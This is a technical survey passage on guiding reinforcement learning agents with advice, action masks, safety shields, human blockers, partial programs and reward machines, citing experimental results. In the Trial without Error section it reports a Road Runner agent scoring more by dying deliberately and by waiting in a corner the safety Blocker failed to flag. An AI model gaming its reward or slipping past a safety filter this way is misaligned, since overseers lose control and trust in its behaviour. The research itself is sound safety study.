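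For each move that leads to the square, the program then changes the agent's starting probability p. The rule simplifies to multiplying the odds of the move, p/(1 − p), by (b + u)/(d + u). Because the uncertainty u is in both the numerator and the denominator, greater uncertainty brings the ratio closer to 1 and weakens the advice.

If the adviser rates a hole −2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, then b = 0 and d = 0.5. The ratio is 0.5/1, which halves the odds of moving there. With four possible moves, the probability of that move falls from 0.25 to 0.143, which becomes 0.16 after the program rescales all four probabilities. If the adviser were completely certain, the ratio would be 0 and the agent would start with no chance of trying the move. If the adviser knew nothing, the ratio would be 1 and the advice would have no effect.

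Dagenais and David tested this on a 12 by 12 grid for 10,000 episodes. The table shows how many times the agent reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs. Without advice, it did so 607 times.

| Uncertainty | Program rates all squares | Person rates 10% of squares | Person rates 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,386 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,727 | 1,718 |
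| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 1,908 | 629 |

Rating about 14 well-chosen squares was nearly as useful as rating all 144, provided the advice had low uncertainty. The experimenters set the uncertainty in these runs. In a separate experiment with two advisers, they used a formula to calculate it from each adviser's distance to the square. The advisers never stated how sure they were, partly because Dagenais and David expected people to find this hard to quantify.

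The advisers also identified the holes and the goal correctly, so adding uncertainty could only weaken good advice. The experiment therefore didn't test the main reason to state uncertainty, which is to limit the damage from wrong advice.

### Learning from actions that someone else chose

An agent that follows advice learns from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning can do this because, whoever chose the action, its update estimates the action's value by assuming that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards.

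Other methods are more sensitive to advised actions. An actor-critic agent learns a policy (the actor) and, in Lin's version, the value of each state under that policy (the critic). Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 0.8 and an adviser makes it take one worth 0.3. The critic then lowers its estimate of the state's value, although the agent would normally have done better. A good adviser can cause the opposite error, leading the critic to overestimate how well the agent would do from that state on its own.

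Lin saw this difference when agents relearned from old experiences. The actor-critic agent did best when it skipped actions that its current policy would choose less than 20% of the time. Q-learning did about equally well with cut-offs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, but it did badly with no cut-off because its neural network shares weights between states, so too many bad examples can distort its other estimates.

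Policy-gradient methods have a similar problem. They train a network to output action probabilities directly, and after an episode they make each action more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. In a typical network, the size of this update is proportional to the reward times (1 − p), where p is the action's probability. Rare actions therefore get large updates, which is correct if the agent chooses them rarely. If an adviser keeps choosing an action to which the agent gives a probability of 0.2, the agent gets the large update far too often.

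Plisnier and colleagues' Actor-Advisor multiplies the two policies as the last step of the network and calculates the update from the combined probabilities. In the three-action example, the push for picking up the key is proportional to 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 instead of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the agent gets less credit for an action that was largely the adviser's choice. When the adviser forces an action, its combined probability is 1 and the push is 0.

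They tested this on a simulated robot that had to find a charging station without falling off a table. One adviser forced it to turn away from the edge, and another forced it to turn when it was close to the station but facing the wrong way. The Actor-Advisor learned faster than an agent whose actions the same advisers simply overrode. Since both advisers forced their actions, the two agents differed only in that the Actor-Advisor ignored those steps in its updates.

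A second experiment used softer advice. An agent learned to cross a five-room building, then advised a new agent in a building where two doors had moved. Plisnier and colleagues added 1 to each of the old agent's action probabilities, so an action it was sure about had a weight of 2 and the others had a weight of 1. A new agent with no preference among its four actions would therefore take the recommended one 40% of the time instead of 25%. The advised agent learned much faster than one without advice. The old agent had great difficulty adjusting when it continued training in the new building, so its policy worked better as advice than as a starting point.

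### What goes wrong when the adviser leaves

Plisnier and colleagues consider it an advantage that forced actions cause no update, because the network's weights don't drift. But the agent also learns nothing directly about what to do in the states where its actions are forced. If the designer removed the adviser at the table's edge, the robot would have to rely on what its network had learned in other states.

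Soft advice can hide the same weakness. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, and the adviser always gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. The combined policy is then right 99% of the time even if the agent's own policy is right only 92% of the time. At those rates, the agent completes the task in 82% of attempts with the adviser and 18% without it.

If an adviser always keeps a Q-learning agent away from bad actions, the agent never learns that they are bad, and their Q-values stay at their initial values. Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning, has an additional weakness because its update uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, rather than the best one. If an adviser always stops a Sarsa agent from stepping onto a trapdoor, the agent learns that the surrounding squares are safe, which is true only while the adviser is there.

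Experimenters should measure the agent's performance without its adviser. Gradually reducing the advice also helps, since the agent can make its own mistakes while some help is still available.

### When to give a limited amount of advice

A person can't watch an agent for thousands of episodes. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, asked how an adviser should use a fixed number of recommendations. Their advisers were trained agents, which could see the new agent's state and actions but not its Q-values. They compared four strategies:

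- Early advising uses all the advice in the first states the agent meets.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the choice matters. The adviser measures importance as the difference between its own highest and lowest Q-values. If the actions are worth 900, 890 and 880, the importance is only 20, but if one of them leads into a ghost and is worth 400, it is 500.
- Mistake correcting gives advice only in important states where the agent has announced that it is about to take a different action from the one the adviser would choose.
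- Predictive advising does the same without the announcement. The adviser trains a classifier on the agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do.

In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, the adviser could make 1,000 recommendations over 1,000 training games. That is about half the number of steps in one well-played game. They tested the agents without advice and compared the areas under the learning curves. The two types of agent used different features to represent the game. The simpler type eventually scored about 2,600 points and the stronger one about 3,800.

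When adviser and agent were both of the simpler type, all four strategies helped. Importance advising beat early advising, and mistake correcting and predictive advising were better than both, with no significant difference between them. When both were of the stronger type, early advising was no better than no advice, but the other three strategies helped, and mistake correcting did best. The most effective adviser in this case spread its corrections over about 100 games, while the simpler agents benefited most when they received nearly all the advice in the first 10 games.

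An adviser can also help an agent that will eventually surpass it. When the simpler type of agent advised the stronger one, early and importance advising made no significant difference, but mistake correcting and predictive advising helped, and the agents outperformed their advisers. When the stronger type advised the simpler one, the adviser predicted only 61% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 79% to 86% in the other Pac-Man experiments, and predictive advising performed slightly worse than importance advising.

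In Mountain Car, with 100 recommendations, mistake correcting and importance advising again had an advantage, but only a small one. The task is easier to learn without advice, and no single move decides the outcome. Predictive advising did worse because the advisers predicted only 44% to 59% of the actions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three actions.

In both games, agents gained more from advice when they learned with Sarsa than with Q-learning. With optimistic starting values, an advised action soon looks worse than the actions the agent hasn't tried, so the agent delays repeating it. Torrey and Taylor therefore used pessimistic starting values, which let the agent benefit much more from advice.

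These results probably overstate how well the three strategies that use importance perform. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of adviser and agent and reported the best, whereas early advising had no threshold to tune. The importance measure is also crude, because a state with one disastrous action and several good ones always counts as important, even after the agent has learned to avoid the disaster.

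### Letting the agent ask

All four strategies require the adviser to watch constantly. In 2016, Ofra Amir and colleagues had the agent ask first, and the adviser answered only if it also considered the state important. This worked about as well as Torrey and Taylor's strategies and took much less of the adviser's attention.

The agent needs to estimate its own uncertainty to ask for advice at the right time. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) train a second network on the same data as the agent's Q-network. They run it 100 times on the current state, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measure how much the Q-values vary. The agent asks for advice if the variation is among the highest 30% of recent values.

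The full method also trains a network to imitate the adviser's answers. After the agent has used up its questions, it can follow the imitator in states where the imitator is confident. It does so in half of the episodes at first and in 10% later.

Sahir and colleagues tested these methods on five Atari games, with trained agents as advisers. The table shows average scores over the whole of training, from ten runs:

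| Game | No advice | Advice at the start | Ask when uncertain | Ask when uncertain, then imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 820 | 822 |
| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | −4.1 | 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 874 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 3,739 | 4,047 |

Asking for advice when uncertain was hardly better than using all the advice at the start. The larger gains came from imitation, which lets the agent use each answer more than once. Sahir and colleagues were surprised that an earlier method, in which the agent asks when its imitator is uncertain, did about as well as the full method.

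In Q*bert, every kind of advice lowered the average score during the first third of training. The advised agents scored between 233 and 308, while the unadvised agent scored 523. Sahir and colleagues don't explain why, but the advised agents may have seen mostly good actions early on and had little evidence about the bad ones. By the end of training, the agent that asked and then imitated had reached 3,654, compared with 2,679 for the unadvised agent.

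## How can an agent be told what not to do?

An adviser who doesn't know the best action may still recognise some bad ones. In DoorKey, for example, an adviser might know that the agent shouldn't drop the key before it has opened the door. The designer can penalise this with a negative reward, or prohibit it by removing "drop" from the agent's choices.

An agent usually has to receive a penalty before it can learn from it. If it keeps its Q-values in a table, it has to drop the key in every state to learn that dropping it is always a bad idea. A prohibition works from the first step, but if it is wrong, the agent can never find out. Advisers instead told Maclin's football players that an action's Q-value was below average. This advice also worked before the players had tried the action, but experience could still overrule it.

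### Removing an action from the choice

A policy network gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. If there are only three actions and their logits are equal, each gets a probability of 1/3.

A hard mask replaces the forbidden action's logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes the action's probability practically 0. The other actions' probabilities rise but keep the same ratios to each other. If three actions are equally likely, masking one raises the other two to 1/2 each. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, masking the second action gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6.

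A softer version subtracts a fixed amount from the action's logit. Subtracting 3 multiplies the action's weight by e⁻³, or about 0.05, so if three actions were equally likely before, the probability of this one falls to 0.05/2.05, or 2.4%. The agent would then take it about 24 times in 1,000 visits to that state, which hardly matters if the action only wastes a move but is far too often if it drives a robot off a table.

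Masks also change what the agent learns. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions, where the agent takes the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the policy gradient for the four logits is 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask removes the third action, the gradient is 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the masked action's logit doesn't change.

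Huang and Ontañón proved that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. The mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and the standard policy-gradient theorem covers both cases. In their experiments, using the mask to choose actions but leaving it out of the update made the policy change far more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, the agent then needed 49% of the training time to learn the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

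In Q-learning, the mask must also apply to the maximum in the update. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and all Q-values start at 0. A forbidden action keeps its value of 0 because the agent never tries it, while the values of the other actions become negative. If the maximum included the forbidden action, the update would overestimate the value of every state where that action is forbidden.

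### Why penalties can fail where masks succeed

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in µRTS, a small strategy game in which the agent had to gather resources. For each command, it chose a square on the map, and the command was invalid unless the square contained a unit it could use. There were usually only two such units, so larger maps had many more invalid choices. The experimenters tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for an invalid action. The table shows average rewards after 500,000 steps, over four runs:

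| Map | Random choice of unit is valid | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the 10 by 10 map, the agents with penalties took between 1.6% and 3.4% of the training time to find their first reward, while those with masks took 0.05%. The agents with the largest penalty earned no reward even on the smallest map. They had stopped choosing invalid units, but the penalty seems to have also discouraged them from exploring.

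*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identified another reason agents do badly without masks. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so each update there lowers its logit. Because the network shares weights between states, the logit also falls at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet. By the time the agent gets there, it may almost never try to descend.

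When a policy's logits are linear in shared features and the agent first visits a state where an action is possible, the action's probability is provably at most e⁻ᴷ/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push on its logit so far. With 10 actions and K = 5, the probability falls from 10% to at most 0.07%. Rewarding the agent for keeping its policy more random stops the probability from falling to zero but makes learning less efficient. A mask avoids the problem because a masked action's logit gets no push. Masking therefore matters most for actions that are rarely possible but essential, such as opening the door in DoorKey.

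### Learning the mask

A mask requires a program that determines which actions are allowed in each state, and such a program may not exist outside the simulator. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained their agents with the true mask while also teaching the network to predict it from the agent's observations. When they replaced the true mask with the predictions after training, the score fell only from 43.9 to 43.2. Agents trained with a mask but not taught to predict it performed very badly when the mask was removed.

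In other tasks, the program exists but is too slow to run for every state and action. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) studies an agent that learns the mask by trying actions. Each try shows for certain whether that action is valid in that state, but the agent still has to find an efficient route to the states it knows least about.

People may also know the rules without being able to tell a program how to recognise when they apply. In one task from Han, Dastani and Wang's *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent sees a Sudoku puzzle as an image. The designer supplies rules, for example that a 1 can't go in a row that already has a 1, but doesn't tell the agent which number is in which square. After each move, the agent learns only whether it broke a rule. It uses this feedback to train a network that reads the image, and a logical circuit excludes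 impossible readings, such as two numbers in the same square. The resulting masks led to faster learning and far fewer violations than the other methods tested.

This agent still has to break rules while it learns to read the image, so its mask doesn't work from the first step. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that errors in a learned mask can also rule out good actions.

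### Shields that look ahead

Whether a move is valid in µRTS depends only on the current state, but judging whether an action is dangerous often requires looking further ahead. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter, called a shield, that blocks an action if it could make a later accident unavoidable.

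One example is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each change.

The designer first writes these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The rule against running dry is G(level > 0). The rule for a valve that has just closed is

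G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) ),

which means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

The designer also supplies a rough model of the tank, in which between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The model doesn't include probabilities or energy use, so the agent has to learn about these itself.

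A program then treats the task as a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and an opponent, which chooses the flows within those limits. The program starts with all the states that obey the rules. It keeps removing states from which the opponent can force the agent out of the set, whatever the agent does, until no such states are left. The agent can stay safe forever from any state that remains.

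The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so a tank holding 94 litres could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

The last step is to connect the shield to the agent. The shield can act before the agent chooses, by offering only safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe action with a safe one. The second arrangement works even with a finished agent that the designer can't modify. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide whether to give the rejected action a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. With the replacement's reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions.

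Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield enforces the rules and blocks an action only when, according to the model, the action could lead to a violation. Their proof assumes that the model includes everything the real environment can do. If water could flow in at 3 litres per second and the model left this out, the tank might overflow. The rules must also cover every danger the designer cares about, and the shield needs correct information about the current state.

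However, the model only needs to specify which events can happen, not their probabilities. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, showed that a rule about avoiding bad states stays safe even if the model includes some events that can't happen, as long as it includes every event that can. If the rule also requires the agent to eventually reach a goal, the model must include exactly the events that can happen.

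Shields often speed up learning too, because the agent wastes less time on accidents. In the water tank, shielded agents found the best policy much faster than unshielded ones. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations but didn't change the score. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in MiniGrid rooms where the agent could slip into lava. The shielded agents soon earned high rewards with few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

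Large tasks can have too many states to analyse in advance. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses only the next few steps while the agent is acting. In a two-player version of the game Snake, the method could look 17 steps ahead in less than a second. Computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method can miss dangers that are further away.

### When some risk is unavoidable

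The tank's shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation. If almost every action carries a tiny risk, such a shield blocks almost every action. The designer may prefer to set a limit instead, for example that the agent may fail in at most 10% of attempts.

Many shields therefore accept an action if it raises the risk only slightly. But these small risks add up. A shield that accepts any single action with a 6% risk will also accept two in a row, for a total risk of 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%. Heck, Macák and colleagues point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that such shields guarantee no particular level of safety.

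They also proved that no shield can both keep the risk within a limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter the left or the right room. Each room contains a shortcut that always destroys the robot, and the limit on destruction is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the rooms destroys the robot half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always destroys the robot. When the robot is in the left room, the shield can't observe what the robot would have done in the right one. The shield must therefore either allow both shortcuts, which isn't safe, or block at least one, which interferes with a safe policy.

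Heck and colleagues' own shields keep track of the risks the agent has already taken. They allow little at first and gradually permit more, while keeping the total risk within the limit. They block significantly less than the other safe shields in the experiments, but may need large records of past situations and actions.

All of this requires known probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) starts with a list of each action's possible outcomes and estimates their probabilities as the agent explores. The shield may be strict at first and adapts as the estimates improve. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates a range for each probability and plans for the worst case within those ranges. Its guarantee depends on the true probabilities lying within the ranges, which is very likely but not certain.

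*ProSh* (2025) does not need a model of the environment. It trains a second network, the backup critic, to estimate future danger, and the safety guarantee depends on how accurate that network is. The estimates can be poor early in training, when the agent most needs protection.

### Warnings about objects

Anyone can say "don't walk into enemies", whereas few people could write a temporal-logic rule. *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) used such warnings in the video game Mario Bros. Each piece of advice or warning links an object to an action, without specifying distances or speeds.

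The agent keeps separate Q-values for each type of object and adds them up for all the objects it can see. At first, advice adds 2,000 to an action's value and a warning subtracts 2,000. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, give an example with a coin and an enemy:

| Action | Coin | Enemy | Total at first | Total after learning |
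|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 | +2,000 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Walk right | +2,000 | −2,000 | 0 | −40 |
| Walk left | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −1 |

An agent with a coin and an enemy to its right might run into the enemy while trying to get the coin, unless it is warned not to walk right. Advice like this adds bonuses and penalties that affect only the agent's choice of action, not its learning updates. The agent follows each piece of advice a fixed number of times, such as 25, for each position of the object, and then relies on what it has learned. By then it can learn that walking right leads to an injury, while walking left only misses a coin. It can also learn where the advice applies. For example, jumping to the right worked when an enemy was a moderate distance to the right, but not when it was directly overhead.

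Adding warnings to the advice roughly doubled the agent's reward. The 2017 paper shows this result for coins, using advice from one of only five participants. The agent with warnings also considered all visible objects together, whereas the original method considered them separately, so the warnings may not explain the whole gain.

Advice without warnings also helped. With the best participant's advice, Mario fell into 16% of chasms after 400 trials, compared with 34% without advice. Deliberately harmful advice did no lasting damage, because the agent soon learned that other actions were better. In one test with coins, the agent had more trouble recovering from mediocre advice, because following it earned some reward and fewer alternatives looked better.

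### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Some dangers are easy to recognise but hard to describe in advance. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The person replaced it with a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over permanently.

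Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the experimenters defined some. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not die on the first level. The person could prevent each of these catastrophes at the last moment without being good at the game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well without any catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had been trained to enter the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't stop. Agents can score more in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. With an early version of the Blocker, the agent learned after 16 million frames to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, a position that the Blocker apparently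 didn't classify as dangerous. Correcting mistakes in the training labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Agents that received only penalties never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty in Pong was larger than anything they could gain in a game. Saunders and colleagues found that the agent kept forgetting to avoid them. After it had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent protected by the Blocker attempted 0.012 catastrophes per game while it was learning, but 0.003 once the experimenters switched learning off. So an agent may need the same penalty more than once.

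The main obstacle is the cost in human time, which they calculated as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt × 120 attempts). The time was short because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, the estimate was at least a year, because the agent may need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall from.

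Later work tries to automate more of this job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent alongside the robot's policy to learn when to take over, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person still watches in case the second agent fails.

### Can the agent stay safe without the filter?

If a filter stops every accident, the agent may never learn what causes one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested this in Snake. Some of the shielded agents also received a penalty of 100 for each action the shield blocked. The table shows wins in 1,000 games after training, for agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks:

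| Training | Tested without shield | Tested with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. Without it, the agent that had trained unprotected won the most games. The penalties helped the shielded agents, but these agents still won fewer games than the unprotected one. This may be because a shielded agent is penalised for a move that could lead to a crash several steps later, while an unprotected agent is penalised for the crash itself, which makes the cause easier to learn.

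The µRTS agents also got worse when their masks were removed. Their average reward fell from 40 to between 17 and 34, depending on the map. A mistake in that game only wasted a move, but a robot that relied on its shield to avoid people would be much more dangerous without it.

Removing the shield gradually may help an agent behave safely without it. Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid tasks where they could observe only part of their situation. Without a shield, the agents broke the safety rule an average of 3,153 times in 5,000 training episodes and 1,023 times in tests afterwards. These averages fell to 1,867 and 502 when the experimenters switched the shield off suddenly after 1,000 episodes, and to 27 and 5 when they instead applied it with a steadily falling probability. Part of the difference during training arises because the gradually removed shield was still active some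 of the time. Gradual removal was also less safe than keeping the shield, since agents that kept it never broke the rule.

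## How can a partial plan or program guide an agent?

A plan such as "key, then door, then goal" fixes the order of the stages and leaves the agent to learn the moves within each one, whereas masks and shields remove individual actions. The form of the plan determines how much the agent still has to learn and how much harm a mistake in the plan does.

### Programs with choices left open

A partial program for DoorKey could look like this:

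```
until the agent has the key:
    if it faces the key, pick it up
    otherwise choose: forward, left or right
until the door is open:
    if it faces the door, open it
    otherwise choose: forward, left or right
until the agent reaches the goal:
    choose: forward, left or right
```

Each "choose" is a choice point, where the agent decides using its Q-values. The program handles everything else. Suppose each of the two rooms has nine squares, ignoring the doorway. Without the program, there are 288 states (18 squares × 4 directions × 2 possibilities for the key × 2 for the door). With six actions, the agent needs 1,728 Q-values. With the program, it faces a choice in at most 36 states before it has the key, another 36 before the door is open and 72 afterwards. With three options in each, it needs at most 432 Q-values. The program also prevents the agent from dropping the key. But the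 reward still comes only at the goal, so the first success depends on luck.

*Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997) builds such programs from small machines that call one another. Each state of a machine takes an action, calls another machine, offers a choice, or stops and returns control to the caller. Parr and Russell tested these programs in a maze with about 3,600 states, where 20% of moves went in the wrong direction. At each junction the agent chose a direction, and a machine for that direction moved it down the corridor. At an obstacle the agent chose among four strategies, two that backed away and two that followed the wall.

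If the program runs for k steps between one choice and the next, the agent's update is

Q(s, m, a) ← Q(s, m, a) + α [ R + γᵏ max Q(s′, m′, a′) − Q(s, m, a) ]

where m is the point in the program at which the agent chose a, R is the discounted reward from those k steps, and s′ and m′ describe the next choice. Each success therefore extends the positive values back by one choice instead of one step. On a 20-step route with five choices, the first choice has a value above zero after five successes instead of 20.

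Ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the level that the agent with machines reached after 270,000. Even after 20,000,000 iterations, it did not perform as well as the agent with machines.

The maze took 37 machines, partly because each direction needed its own. In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell added features of ordinary programming languages, such as subroutines with parameters, so that one "walk" routine could serve all directions. They also added interrupts, which let a delivery robot clean its camera lens whenever the lens got dirty, without a separate instruction at every point in the program. The maze now took 7 machines, and the robot's task took 9 instead of 63. The robot's task had 38,400 states but only 7,816 choice points, which cut the number of Q-values from 307,200 to 15,800.

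*State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2002) moved these ideas into the programming language Lisp. The agent could also ignore state details that don't matter for a particular choice, which further sped up learning in two versions of a simulated taxi task.

### What a wrong program costs

These agents provably converge to the best policy that the program allows, which may not be the best policy for the task. Suppose that in some episodes the DoorKey door is already open and the goal is 10 steps away. The program still makes the agent fetch the key, so the route takes 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.14 instead of 0.39. If the key were missing, the agent would never leave the first loop.

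Andre and Russell's delivery robot shows that a sensible program can be wrong. They assumed that the robot should patrol four locations unless it had mail to deliver, but the rewards made waiting in the mail room the best behaviour. The agent learned to wait there anyway, by using the navigation routine to stay where it was instead of travelling to its destination. When Andre and Russell changed the program to prevent this, the agent learned a worse policy.

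A designer who is unsure can leave more choices to the agent. In the maze, following a wall could trap the agent in some obstacles, while backing away always worked but could waste time. Parr and Russell included both strategies and let the agent learn when to use each.

Another option is to add a routine to the agent's ordinary actions. In *A Task Specification Language for Bootstrap Learning*, Fasel, Quinlan and Stone gave an agent a routine that stacked three blocks in the right order, but only if all three were on the table. The agent learned faster with the routine, but it sometimes took apart a half-built stack in order to use it, and the extra action gave the agent more to learn about.

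### Advice about the order of events

Temporal logic, which designers of shields use to state safety rules, can also express a plan that the agent is free to abandon. With F for "eventually" and X again for "at the next step", the advice to fetch the key before going to the door is

F( at key ∧ X F at door ).

In *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues convert such a formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states and the events that lead from one to the next. Here the states are "waiting for the key", "waiting for the door" and "done". The automaton tracks how much of the advice the agent has followed.

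Their agent uses a variant of R-MAX, an algorithm that learns a model of where each action leads. Ordinary R-MAX assumes that any unfamiliar action earns the largest possible reward, so in practice the agent keeps heading for the nearest unfamiliar action. The variant heads for the one that seems closest to the next step of the advice, and avoids actions that seem to violate the advice. To judge closeness, the agent needs a rough estimate of distance, which in the experiments was the number of squares to the object, ignoring walls.

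If the only unfamiliar actions left seem to violate the advice, the agent tries them anyway. It eventually learns about everything it can reach, so it converges to an optimal policy if actions have predictable effects, and to a nearly optimal one otherwise. Bad advice can delay this convergence but not prevent it.

In one experiment, even good advice delayed an agent in finding the best policy. The agent had to fetch a key and reach a door in a 25 by 50 room. It lost 1 point per move and 10 for stepping on nails, and gained 1,000 at the door. An agent advised to fetch the key and then go to the door soon found a policy that worked, but it took longer to find the best one than an agent without advice. The advised agent spent its time on promising places, while the other explored its surroundings more systematically.

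The second experiment used ten random maps, each with four rooms in a row. The maps also contained holes, and falling into one lost the agent 1,000 points and ended the episode. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice to fetch each key and then go to a door didn't help, because the agent always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid nails and holes worked better, and combining both kinds of advice worked best.

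On one map, Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested misleading advice that directed the agent to a place far from any good route. They describe the results as comparable to those in the nail room but give no figures. All their tests used actions with predictable effects.

### Reward machines

The automaton above affects only exploration, but a reward machine uses a similar automaton to define the reward itself. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent might as well see how it works.

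In one of their tasks, the agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in the stage "no coffee" and moves to "has coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee. Reaching the office in the second stage earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration in either stage ends the episode with no reward. A separate program, the labelling function, detects these events. The agent learns a Q-value for each combination of state, stage and action, so it can behave differently in the same corridor depending on whether it has the coffee.

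The machine also lets the agent learn about every stage from a single step. Suppose the agent walks into the office without coffee. It gets no reward, but the machine specifies that the same move with coffee would have earned a reward of 1. With α = 0.5 and Q-values that start at 0, the agent can raise the move's value in the "has coffee" stage to 0.5, so it learns about the end of the task before it ever finds the coffee. With a table of Q-values, this method still converges to the best policy.

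*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) explains that updating every stage with each experience works because the machine's stage affects only the reward, not what the agent's actions do. If a task has phases in which the same action has different effects, an agent that misjudges the phase will update every stage with the wrong experience. The method also helps little in DoorKey, where an agent without the key can't get through the locked door and so can't discover the route to the goal early.

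In the experiments, agents that reused each step this way always did better than agents that learned only about their current stage. Reusing steps takes more computation, since each step produces one update per stage.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for getting from each stage to the next. It often learned faster at first but settled on worse policies, because each policy finishes its own stage as quickly as possible. In the coffee task, the agent goes to the nearest coffee even if another one lies on a shorter route to the office. When a simulated cheetah had to run back and forth between two points, the hierarchical agent completed about 6 laps and the one that reused experience about 9. The hierarchical agent reached each point at full speed and overshot, while the other learned to slow down before turning.

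The ranking reversed when the cheetah had to pass a series of points and earned its reward only at the last one. The hierarchical agent got a signal at every point. The other agent rarely found a reward by imagining a different stage, and its results were unreliable.

*Do It for HER* (2026) addresses this kind of sparse reward by reusing experience across stages and combining this with hindsight replay. In hindsight replay, the agent also learns from failed attempts by treating a state it reached as if it had been the goal.

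### Machines written by other models

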